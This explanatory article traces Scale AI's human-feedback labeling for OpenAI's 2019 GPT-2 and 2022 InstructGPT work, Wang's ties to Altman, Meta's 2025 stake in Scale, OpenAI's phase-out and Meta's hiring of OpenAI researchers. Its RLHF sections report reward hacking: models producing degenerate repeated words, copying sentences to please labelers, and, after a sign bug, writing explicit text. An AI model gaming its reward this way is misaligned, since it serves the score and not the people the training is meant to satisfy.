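# Alexandr Wang, Sam Altman and OpenAI: from Scale AI partner to Meta rival

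## Scale AI's human-feedback work for OpenAI and Wang's friendship with Altman, 2016 to 2024

Alexandr Wang and Sam Altman are American technology executives whose companies worked together for about six years and then became competitors. Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Wang co-founded Scale AI in 2016 and led it until June 2025, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired him to lead its AI effort. Scale's main business is data labeling. It pays people to tag, write, rank or check examples that developers use to train AI models. OpenAI bought data labeling from Scale for some of its best-known research. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Altman lived for a while in Wang's apartment.

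Wang, the son of two physicists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to start a company. In 2016 he and Lucy Guo applied to Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds and coaches very young companies, with a plan for a doctor-booking app, according to Bloomberg's profile of him, carried in The Star as *Scale AI’s Wang brings to Meta knowledge* (2025). Altman headed Y Combinator at the time, and the public record of his connection with Wang starts there. The published recollection of the ten-minute admission interview comes from a different partner, Jessica Livingston, who leaned toward thinking Wang arrogant but still considered him "worth funding". Within weeks the founders dropped the app and started selling labeled data.

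At first, contractors around the world mostly marked vehicles, signs and pedestrians in images from self-driving cars. By 2023, according to TIME's *Alexandr Wang*, Scale was a $7 billion company with Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its clients, and it outsourced work to more than 200,000 people in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some of them reportedly earned less than $1 an hour, and labor-rights groups accused the company of running "digital sweatshops". Scale said its economists reviewed pay every quarter to keep it fair.

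Language models needed a different kind of label. Unlike whether a picture contains a pedestrian, whether one summary of a news story is better than another is a matter of judgment, and no simple formula can compute it. OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, using a learned prediction of their preferences as the score. Scale's job was to supply the human preferences this training required.

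### The 2019 experiment

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model had four tasks: continue a passage from a novel cheerfully, continue it with vivid physical description, summarize a Reddit post, and summarize a news article. The paper's co-authors included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

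For the cheerful-continuation task, GPT-2 read a short excerpt and wrote four possible next sentences. OpenAI's software sent the excerpt and the four continuations to Scale's software. A Scale worker picked the happiest continuation, and Scale's software returned a number from 0 to 3 identifying it. The researchers had earlier asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently, and scores drifted as the model changed. Asking workers to pick one continuation avoided both problems.

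Next the researchers trained a reward model, which is a model that predicts from human choices how highly people would rate an output. It assigns each text a number *r*(*x*, *y*), or *r*₀ to *r*₃ for short when there are four texts, and training adjusts those numbers to fit the labelers' picks, using this expression:

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}[\log p], \qquad p = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0} + e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3}}$$

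The fraction *p* is the reward model's probability that the labeler would choose the text they chose, and 𝔼 is the average over all the collected choices. Suppose the four texts have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1. Raising *e* to those powers gives about 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 5.09, so the first text gets a probability of 2.72/5.09, or 0.53, and the last gets 0.07. The logarithm is −0.63 if the labeler picked the first text and −2.63 if they picked the last, because the model's prediction was much worse in that case.

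Higher is better here, which makes the word "loss" confusing, because a loss is normally something to minimize. Ziegler and colleagues left out a minus sign. Training maximizes the log-probability of the labelers' choices, or equivalently minimizes its negative. Minimizing the expression as printed would produce a reward model that gives low scores to the responses the labelers chose.

With a reward model in hand, GPT-2 could practice without a person reading every attempt. It wrote a text, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring texts more likely. Each run went through two million such attempts, with at most 60,000 human choices behind the scores. That is a lot of weight to put on a small sample of human opinion, and a model under this kind of pressure will find whatever the reward model gets wrong. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty:

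$$R = r - \beta \, \bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \rho(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here *R* is the reward after the penalty, ρ is the original language model, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from ρ. For the news summaries, β was 0.1. If the model in training was ten times as likely as the original to write a given summary, the penalty reduced that summary's reward by 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. Without the penalty, the cheerful continuations turned into strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which presumably scored well for happiness but made little sense.

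The penalty still allows the model to move far from its original behavior. Ziegler and colleagues note that the best possible policy under it multiplies each text's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With β at 0.1, a one-unit advantage in reward raises a summary's probability relative to another's by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small but consistent errors in what the labelers reward can therefore have a large effect on what the model writes.

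For the hardest version of the experiment, OpenAI wanted people to judge fresh output while the model was still training. Scale AI's summary of the job, *OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week*, gives the requirement as about 5,000 labels an hour with a delay of under 30 minutes. Around the clock, that rate comes to 840,000 labels a week, so the million in the title describes capacity; the largest training run in the experiment used 60,000 labels. Workers could not check one another's answers in the usual way at that speed, so Scale had a few trusted labelers answer a large batch of questions and hid the ones they agreed on in the freelancers' queue as tests. Freelancers who did badly on the tests lost access to the work. Ziegler and colleagues describe a weakness in this method. The tests used text from the original GPT-2, so as the model in training changed its style, a worker could in principle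 tell a test from a real question.

### Labelers who liked copying

The model needed very little human feedback to learn a style. When it was tuned on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. Increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 made almost no difference. Labelers also preferred the version trained on human feedback 77% of the time over one trained against an automatic classifier of positive and negative product reviews.

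Summarization went worse. After 60,000 labels, the model had mostly learned to copy, though it had some skill at skipping greetings and other preamble. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The only alternative that beat it on both kinds of text was a program that copied the first three sentences.

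Copying does help with accuracy, because a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries and found 26 and 29 of them accurate. A model trained in the ordinary way, on human-written summaries, managed only 8 and 19. OpenAI had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and hadn't mentioned copying, so labelers who favored copied sentences were partly doing what it had asked. But that doesn't explain why they preferred the copies to competent human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were looking mainly for copied sentences, which are quick to spot, so that they could get through the queue fast. OpenAI's own post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2*, concedes that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own".

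The agreement figures lead to the same conclusion. When two of the researchers judged the same set of four texts, they chose the same favorite about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The paper's main text puts agreement between the researchers and Scale's labelers at only 38% for cheerfulness and 46% for Reddit summaries. The appendix instead gives those two numbers as the agreement between one labeler and another, and lists researcher-to-labeler agreement as 44% and 38%, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. On either set of figures, the labels were informative, but much less so than the researchers' own judgments.

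The 96% figure should be read with caution because the people who judged the finished summaries came from the same Scale workforce whose choices had trained the model, and they worked from the same instructions. If they rewarded copying during training, they would reward it again in the test. Ziegler and colleagues called such an evaluation "perilous" because a high score shows that the model learned to please these labelers, but not whether pleasing them was the right goal. The researchers therefore published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

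Ziegler and colleagues thought data quality limited their results, but they attributed much of the problem to collecting labels during training, which was OpenAI's choice rather than Scale's. By the time Scale's system caught a careless worker, some of that worker's answers might already have shaped the reward model. For later work, the researchers planned to collect labels in batches, with time to check each batch. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper, praised Scale in a testimonial on the company's web page *Annotation and Collection for Content & Language*. He said OpenAI's tasks had "significant ambiguity in correct answers" and credited Scale with adapting its quality checks to suit. A testimonial on a vendor's site is weak evidence of quality, but this one fits the paper's account of a supplier doing a difficult job under awkward conditions.

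In a fairly well-known accident during the project, a programming error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to get the lowest ratings while still writing fluent English. Labelers had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage was. Scale's workers kept rating it while the researchers slept. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested that any labeler should be able to halt a run, as a Toyota worker can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord.

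### InstructGPT

Three years later, OpenAI applied the same basic method to a much larger model and a much broader range of tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI retrained GPT-3, which often continued a user's request as if it were text from a web page instead of carrying it out. OpenAI called the retrained models InstructGPT.

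"We hired a team of about 40 contractors on Upwork and through ScaleAI," they write. (Upwork is an online marketplace for freelancers.) Training then went in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of instructions, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts, most of which the contractors had also written.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. This set had about 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers. Ranking is efficient: an ordering of four answers contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and an ordering of nine contains 36.
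3. The model practiced on about 31,000 further customer prompts, with the reward model as judge and, as in 2019, a penalty for drifting.

The reward formula now worked on pairs of answers, and its printed version included the minus sign missing from the earlier one. If the better answer's reward is one unit higher than the worse one's, the reward model predicts a 0.73 chance that a labeler prefers it.

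Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, labelers chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3, though the contractors' pay was an additional cost. These results were good advertising for Scale, which sells human feedback, and the company publicized them. *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), published on Scale's website, is a write-up of a talk Long Ouyang gave to a Scale audience, including the advice that a budget might be better spent on human feedback than on computing power.

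The 2019 warning about testing a model on the people who trained it still applied, but the researchers partly addressed it. They hired a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group had. That rules out the possibility that the model had merely learned the quirks of forty individuals. It is weaker evidence against biases that both groups might share, since the new labelers came from the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had mostly learned the preferences of English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote.

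Neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Andresen says how many of the forty labelers came from Scale. Andresen says only that OpenAI combined freelancers it had hired itself with specialized labelers whom Scale recruited. Scale therefore can't be credited with all of InstructGPT's human feedback, or with any particular share of it.

The division of labor had also changed. In 2019 Scale trained the workers and ran the quality checks. In 2022 OpenAI screened the candidates itself, testing, for instance, how well they spotted sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. It then trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. As far as the published accounts show, Scale supplied only workers for this project, and OpenAI was also getting workers from Upwork. Scale's position looks weaker than it had been three years earlier.

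### Housemates and business partners

Between those two projects, Altman lived in Wang's San Francisco apartment for several months of the pandemic, according to Cory Weinberg's profile of Wang in The Information, a technology news site. Wang threw a party there for his 24th birthday in January 2021, and one guest remembered Altman working at a desk for part of it. Altman was also listed as a speaker at a conference organized by Scale AI, with a talk on the future of AI research.

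The timing gives only limited support to the idea that Wang's friendship with Altman brought Scale its contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers were already using Scale in 2019, before the two men shared a home, although Altman had known of the company since its Y Combinator days. None of the published accounts of the friendship reports that Altman steered work to Scale, but they do show that Wang had unusually easy access to the head of one of his most important customers.

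In August 2023 Scale, which already sold labels to OpenAI, took on a second role helping to sell OpenAI's models to other companies. OpenAI announced that it was working with Scale as "a preferred partner" for businesses that wanted to fine-tune GPT-3.5, meaning to train it further on their own data. Scale AI's *OpenAI Names Scale as Preferred Partner to Fine-Tune GPT-3.5* (2023) used the phrase "OpenAI's preferred fine-tuning partner", which sounds more exclusive.

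The showcase customer was Brex, a financial services company whose founders were friends of Wang's. Brex had been using GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger and more expensive model, to write short memos explaining employees' expenses, but wanted something cheaper and faster. Scale's workers labeled Brex's data, Scale fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on it, and the fine-tuned model beat the standard GPT-3.5 in 66% of comparisons. Scale did not publish the number of memos or how it judged them, so the figure is best read as marketing. The announcement quoted Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, praising Scale's experience with large companies, which suggests that OpenAI's management was content to be publicly associated with Scale in 2023.

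Three months later, OpenAI's board fired Altman and looked for a temporary replacement. The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Wang and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, both turned down the job before Emmett Shear took it. Wang would have been replacing a friend and running one of Scale's customers. The report does not give his reasons for declining.

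The two men stayed on good terms in public. When *Time* put Wang on its 2024 list of the 100 most influential people, Altman wrote the entry and called him a "longtime friend". The same year Altman teased him on Twitter about his social life, telling him that "truly no one flies in and out to more parties than you" and that it looked like a full-time job. Socializing more or less was a job for Wang, who, according to The Star, kept up with a huge number of people across the industry, junior and senior, and knew what they were working on.

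### From cheap labels to expert ones

By then the kind of work Scale had done for OpenAI in 2019, such as picking the happiest of four sentences, was going out of date. Almost anyone could do that work, but as the models improved, their developers needed people who could tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one in law, medicine or molecular biology, and such people are scarce and expensive. In a November 2024 post listed in its *Company Updates & Technology Articles*, Scale AI described a surge in demand, which it dated to 2023, for data "requiring expertise across all domains of human knowledge".

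The Information reported that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer doctorate-level questions. One question required comparing methods for testing thousands of genetic variants linked to heart disease on a budget of under $50,000. Answers took about two hours on average, so each cost roughly $200. In 2019, by contrast, Scale's freelancers produced thousands of labels an hour.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), Scale tried to adapt to the market by recruiting contractors with doctorates and other advanced degrees. But OpenAI came to prefer other suppliers.

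## Meta's investment in Scale and OpenAI's withdrawal, April to June 2025

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, its newest language models, to a lukewarm response from developers. It held back the largest version, Llama 4 Behemoth, because its leaders thought the model improved too little on earlier ones, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began asking people for advice, including Wang.

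### A phone call and a memo

Wang was in a staff meeting when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask if he had time for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, by Zuckerberg's recollection, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. The memo's first point was that Meta needed "talent density", meaning a small team made up almost entirely of exceptional researchers, rather than a lot of people. The second was that Meta should be willing to start again from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama 4's direction and ready to rebuild the team, so he needed someone who could persuade top researchers to leave their labs.

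The two men gave this account themselves in October 2026, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells it. They were on the podcast to talk about a new Meta model while the partnership was going well, which may have made them remember its beginning more favorably. Zuckerberg was also paraphrasing the memo a year and a half later. Some evidence from 2025 supports their account. Fortune reported in June 2025 that the two had begun spending more time together in April, and in July Zuckerberg told investors that he was building "an elite, talent-dense team", according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025).

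In another interview published in October 2026, with the podcaster David Senra, Wang recalled telling Zuckerberg before the deal that Meta would be unusually well placed if AI became very powerful. He argued that AI would take over people's chores and they would spend more time on friends and hobbies, which they already use Instagram and WhatsApp for. The summary above the Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), puts the deal five or six weeks after the first call. Six weeks before the announcement was May 1, so either the call came at the very end of April or the five or six weeks run to an informal agreement before the announcement.

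### The terms

Scale and Meta announced the deal on June 12, 2025. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake without voting rights. The price valued Scale at more than $29 billion, over twice its $13.8 billion valuation in its 2024 fundraising. Wang moved to Meta to work on superintelligence but kept a seat on Scale's board. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, became interim chief executive (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*).

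Reports differ on the price. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, puts it at $14.35 billion, which explains most of the small differences. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) relied on unnamed sources for its "around $15 billion", and the $14.8 billion in some reports looks like a similar early estimate. The lawyers' figure fits the announced valuation best. Paying $14.35 billion for 49% implies a company worth $29.3 billion, while $15 billion would imply $30.6 billion. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the company had put $15.1 billion into privately held companies that quarter, but that total included investments other than Scale.

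Scale agreed to distribute the proceeds of Meta's investment to its shareholders and to staff with vested equity, who also kept a stake in the company, so "investment" is a slightly misleading word. Greg Martin, who works on sales of shares in private companies, later asked of Scale, "did it kind of already have its exit?", meaning the long-awaited sale or stock listing that would let investors cash out.

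Only about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees went with Wang. Microsoft, Google and Amazon had made comparable arrangements with the startups Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, hiring their leaders without buying the companies. CNBC's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) explains that such deals spare the buyer much of the regulatory trouble of a full acquisition. Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, said people "mischaracterize" Meta's deal when they call it an acquihire, a purchase made mainly to get the staff. Meta did get a large stake in a working supplier and an agreement to expand its business with that supplier, which the other deals mostly lacked. Still, Meta probably would not have paid so much without Wang.

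At a company meeting the day after the announcement, Wang cried while telling the staff how he had started Scale as a student, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). He and Droege shook hands and hugged, and the meeting ended after half an hour without questions.

### What a labeling supplier can see

A developer that buys human feedback has to share confidential information with its supplier. Labelers have to read a model's answers to rank them, so they see the output of unreleased models, as they did in Scale's early work for OpenAI. Anyone who reads enough of that output can learn what the model does well and where it fails. The labelers also need instructions that describe the behavior the developer wants to reward. A competitor who knew about a lab's orders could also guess what the lab was working on months before any announcement,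 for example if it suddenly asked for thousands of difficult chemistry problems or for examples of someone completing office tasks on a computer.

Scale's customers often shared proprietary data and prototype products with the company, according to a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana as *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Five people told Reuters that companies competing with Meta feared exposing their research priorities and plans.

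Meta's shares gave it no obvious way to get such information. A Scale spokesperson told CNBC that Meta had no voting power, and the two companies did not integrate their products. Wang's position was more awkward. He had run Scale for nine years and still knew what he had learned about its customers. He now worked for one of their competitors but remained a Scale director, and directors normally hear about a company's biggest accounts. 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese news brief from that December, calls him chairman of the board, which, if correct, is a bigger role than the one Scale announced in 2025.

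In a press release quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Winds Down Involvement With Scale AI*, Scale promised to keep "safeguarding customer data" and described itself as independent. It gave Reuters a similar assurance. Scale did not explain in either statement, as quoted, how this would work, for instance whether Wang would leave the room when the board discussed Meta's competitors, or who inside Scale could open a customer's files. The reports from June 2025 describe a fear of leaks but no actual leak, though the fear could be reason enough for a customer with other suppliers to leave.

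### Friar's remark and the phase-out

OpenAI at first said it would keep working with Scale, one of many vendors it bought data from. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, made the remarks at the Viva Technology conference in Paris right after the deal became public, and Nolan reported them on June 16. "We don't want to ice the ecosystem," Friar said. She argued that acquisitions were going to happen and that companies would slow innovation if they shut one another out.

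On June 18, two days after Nolan's report, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company was phasing out its work with Scale (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Is Phasing Out Its Work With Scale AI After Meta Deal*, 2025). News outlets were also reporting that day on Altman's complaint about Meta's offers to OpenAI's staff.

The two statements are partly compatible. Reuters had already reported that OpenAI decided months earlier to pull back from Scale and that Friar expected to keep it as one vendor among many, and a company can cut its orders while keeping a supplier. But a phase-out ends with no orders, and Friar had given no hint of that. OpenAI may have made the final decision in the days between her talk and the confirmation, or it may have decided earlier and Friar was being tactful or didn't know.

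### Did Meta's deal cause the split?

An OpenAI spokesperson said that Scale supplied a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI had started winding down its work with Scale before Meta bought its stake. Over the previous six to 12 months, OpenAI had concluded that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, because it was now building models that reason through problems and agents that carry out tasks. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI was relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which finds experts to help train AI models, according to Fortune's version of the story.

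OpenAI's account puts the start of the wind-down six to 12 months before June 2025, between June and December 2024. That is at least four months before Zuckerberg called Wang, so if the dates are right, the wind-down can't have begun as a response to the deal. Reuters' sources had also described an earlier pullback before the spokesperson confirmed one, and Forbes had reported that the wind-down had been going on for months. The evidence for OpenAI's account is decent, but OpenAI had a reason to play down the effect of a competitor's purchase, and the anonymous sources may have worked at OpenAI.

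The claim about expertise is harder to accept. By 2025 Scale earned most of its revenue from its own network of experts, and a single annotation could cost as much as $100. Google, whose needs were much like OpenAI's, had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, so it evidently still valued Scale's data. OpenAI may well have found better experts elsewhere, but its spokesperson gave no comparison of quality or price.

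Google's behavior is also the best evidence that the Meta deal mattered. Like OpenAI, Google had already been spreading its work among more suppliers, in its case for over a year. Reuters' sources said that in the week of the deal, Google held talks with several of Scale's competitors and sought to end all its key contracts with Scale because of Meta's moves. Google's spending had made up about a sixth of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024. According to the same report, Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was looking to leave.

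Scale's competitors were pleased. Jonathan Siddharth, who runs the data supplier Turing, said that neutrality was "no longer optional". Garrett Lord of Handshake, which recruits experts with doctorates, claimed that demand had "tripled overnight". *OpenAI Begins 'Phasing Out' Scale AI, but It's Not Because of Meta* (Johnivan, 2025) quotes Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, on a "huge influx" of customers leaving Scale. All three stood to gain if customers left Scale, so their claims may be exaggerated, but they agree with what Reuters heard about the customers.

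OpenAI could have followed the same course as Google, gradually shifting to other suppliers and then leaving quickly once Meta owned almost half of Scale. That would fit both the early wind-down and the change between Friar's remark and the spokesperson's. But nobody at OpenAI has said so in these reports, and one customer's motives are only indirect evidence of another's. Journalists working from the same Bloomberg story disagreed about the cause. Johnivan's headline rules out Meta, while PYMNTS opens by blaming Scale's ties to Meta, a reason the spokesperson never gave.

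OpenAI's need for Scale was probably already shrinking, and the Meta deal probably removed any reason to keep buying what it still needed from Scale. The published evidence does not show how much business remained, or whether OpenAI would have kept buying a little from Scale if Wang had stayed. OpenAI's monthly orders from late 2024 onward and the date it decided to stop altogether would help answer these questions, but neither is public. The reports do not quote Altman or Wang on OpenAI's decision and give no sign of whether their friendship delayed or otherwise affected it.

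### Scale after the deal

Scale declined to comment on OpenAI's decision. In a blog post days after the Meta announcement, Droege had denied that the company was "winding down". In July 2025 he laid off 200 employees, about 14% of the workforce, and Scale stopped working with 500 contractors. In a memo to staff, he mainly blamed the data-labeling business for hiring too many people too quickly, and also cited "shifts in market demand", according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*.

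That November, Cinelli, the finance chief, told CNBC that Scale was "not captive to Meta" and still worked with all the major AI labs, but he wouldn't name them. The customer list on Scale's website included Meta but no longer included OpenAI, Google or xAI.

Scale told Forbes that it took in just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million in 2024, and in *Scale's next era* (2026) it called this its biggest year of revenue ever. It also said that its data business did best in the second half of the year, after the deal, and had become profitable. These are Scale's own figures, and they don't quite agree with one another. In August 2025 a spokesperson told CNBC that 2024 revenue was close to $1 billion, which would mean little growth in 2025. Meta had also agreed to buy more from Scale as part of the deal, so the 2025 total doesn't show that the other labs came back.

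Droege shifted investment from data labeling toward building AI applications for large companies and governments. In July 2026, Scale appointed Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as its permanent chief executive. The company expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

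In December 2026 Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that serves the leading AI labs, but said it was still investing in that work. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the labs whose models the team helps improve. This could mean OpenAI had resumed buying from Scale, or had never completely stopped, but the list could just as easily be out of date.

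## Meta's recruiting of OpenAI researchers and the public argument over it, June to August 2025

Meta needed researchers for the team Wang was about to lead, and many of the people it wanted worked for Altman. On June 17, 2025, the day before OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving Scale, Altman complained about Meta's offers on Uncapped, a podcast hosted by his brother Jack. He said Meta had approached "a lot of people on our team" with "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in annual pay. TechRepublic's *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers* quotes him as "really happy that, at least so far, none of our best people" had accepted.

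According to BBC News' *OpenAI boss*, Altman said he respected Meta's aggression but didn't think it was "great at innovation". He thought people stayed at OpenAI for its culture and mission, and for the economic rewards that would follow from them.

The first replies came on June 26. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office after it hired them from Google DeepMind in late 2024, were going to Meta. Beyer wrote on X that the $100 million story about them was "fake news". Another user guessed that Altman had mentioned the number so that anyone Meta approached would feel lowballed. Beyer answered, "Yes, it was a brilliant move, gotta give him that" (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*).

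The same day, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, addressed the subject at a company meeting, in remarks leaked to The Verge. "Sam is just being dishonest here," he said. "He's suggesting that we're doing this for every single person." Altman had said "a lot of people", a weaker claim than the one Bosworth denied. Bosworth also complained that Altman was countering Meta's offers (Shibu, 2025, *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*). He told staff that Meta had a small number of leadership jobs to fill and that the people for those jobs "do command a premium".

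### What the $100 million covered

Much of this argument was about which measure of pay people meant. A signing bonus is a one-time payment for joining. First-year pay is that bonus plus salary and any stock the recruit receives in the first twelve months. A multi-year package is the total over the whole contract, usually mostly in stock, and a recruit who leaves early may lose part of it.

A hypothetical contract might be worth $300 million over four years, including $110 million in the first year: a $10 million signing bonus, $1 million in salary and $99 million in stock. Calling this a $300 million deal or a $110 million year would be accurate, but calling it a $100 million signing bonus would overstate the bonus by a factor of ten.

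Altman's words, taken literally, describe a $100 million bonus plus more than $100 million a year, or over $500 million in four years. The commentator M.G. Siegler thought he more likely meant that the bonus and yearly pay together exceeded $100 million. Wired's reporting fits Siegler's reading better. According to The Decoder (2025), Wired's sources described packages of up to $300 million over four years, sometimes with more than $100 million in the first year, and said at least ten such offers had gone to OpenAI employees.

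The denials were narrower than they sounded:

- Beyer denied that he and his two colleagues had received $100 million. He wasn't speaking for anyone else.
- Bosworth denied that such offers were common. According to Wired, he also told employees that $100 million was the total compensation offered to some new hires and not a signing bonus.
- Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called reports of $300 million packages false and said the company's pay had been "misrepresented all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The same article says that none of the first ten people to leave OpenAI for Meta had been offered $300 million.
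- Zuckerberg, asked in a mid-July interview about packages of $100 million to $200 million, said those figures weren't accurate by themselves.

Total pay could still have reached $100 million for a few people. Altman seems to have been roughly right about the size of the largest offers but wrong to call them signing bonuses. He probably heard the figures from employees deciding whether to accept an offer from Meta, who had some reason to overstate them.

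Reports also disagree about how firmly Meta had promised the money. Wired's sources said some of the stock vested immediately, so the recruit owned it from the start. Bloomberg reported that the grants typically depended on performance and could take longer than the usual four years to vest. Both may be true of different recruits. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* notes that the offers also included compensation for equity that recruits forfeited by leaving their old companies.

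Even the lower estimates were far above Meta's normal pay. Its median employee earned $417,400 in 2024, so $100 million is about 240 years of median pay. Javier Olivan, its best-paid executive that year, received $25.5 million.

### The researchers who left

Four more OpenAI researchers signed with Meta on June 27, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2025). On June 30, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in a memo to staff. He named Wang chief AI officer and head of the division, which Wang would lead with Nat Friedman. Both men had reportedly turned down Altman's job in 2023. The memo, which leaked to Fortune (2025), listed eleven new researchers, seven of them from OpenAI. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung followed in July, according to Wired's sources, cited by Gil in *Zuckerberg Isn’t Done Stealing OpenAI’s Crown Jewels*.

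| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Move public by |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai | Set up the Zurich office | June 26 |
| Trapit Bansal | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; the o-series models | June 26 |
| Jiahui Yu | Led the perception team; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | June 28 |
| Shuchao Bi | GPT-4o's voice mode; o4-mini | June 28 |
| Hongyu Ren | Led a post-training group; GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3, o4-mini | June 28 |
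| Shengjia Zhao | Led work on synthetic data; ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1, o3 | June 28 |
| Huiwen Chang | GPT-4o's image generation | June 30 |
| Ji Lin | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3, o4-mini | June 30 |
| Jason Wei | o3 and deep research | July 16 |
| Hyung Won Chung | o1 and deep research; agents | July 16 |

(Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful product, including the human-feedback methods of InstructGPT. Synthetic data is training material that a model generates.)

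Eight of the twelve had worked on OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Meta had yet to release a reasoning model, so it was hiring people who had already helped build one. Many of the credits come from Zuckerberg's memo, which generously calls several recruits "co-creator" of models that large teams built. OpenAI listed more than 20 people as foundational researchers on o1 alone.

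Nusca and Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, judged that Altman appeared to be at least partially incorrect in saying that Meta had hired none of OpenAI's "best people". He had, however, qualified the claim with "at least so far", and the first of these moves became public about a week later. Cheng Lu, an OpenAI engineer, called the departure of Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren "a huge loss" in a tweet he later deleted, and said he was disappointed that the company's leaders hadn't kept them.

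### Chen's memo

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff on Slack that weekend that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said he and Altman were working "around the clock" to talk to people with offers, and that they were "recalibrating comp" and looking for new ways to reward top researchers. But he wouldn't keep anyone "at the price of fairness to others". Wired obtained the memo, and The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* quotes it at length. Quartz presents some of the same words as something Chen told Wired, although he wrote them privately to staff.

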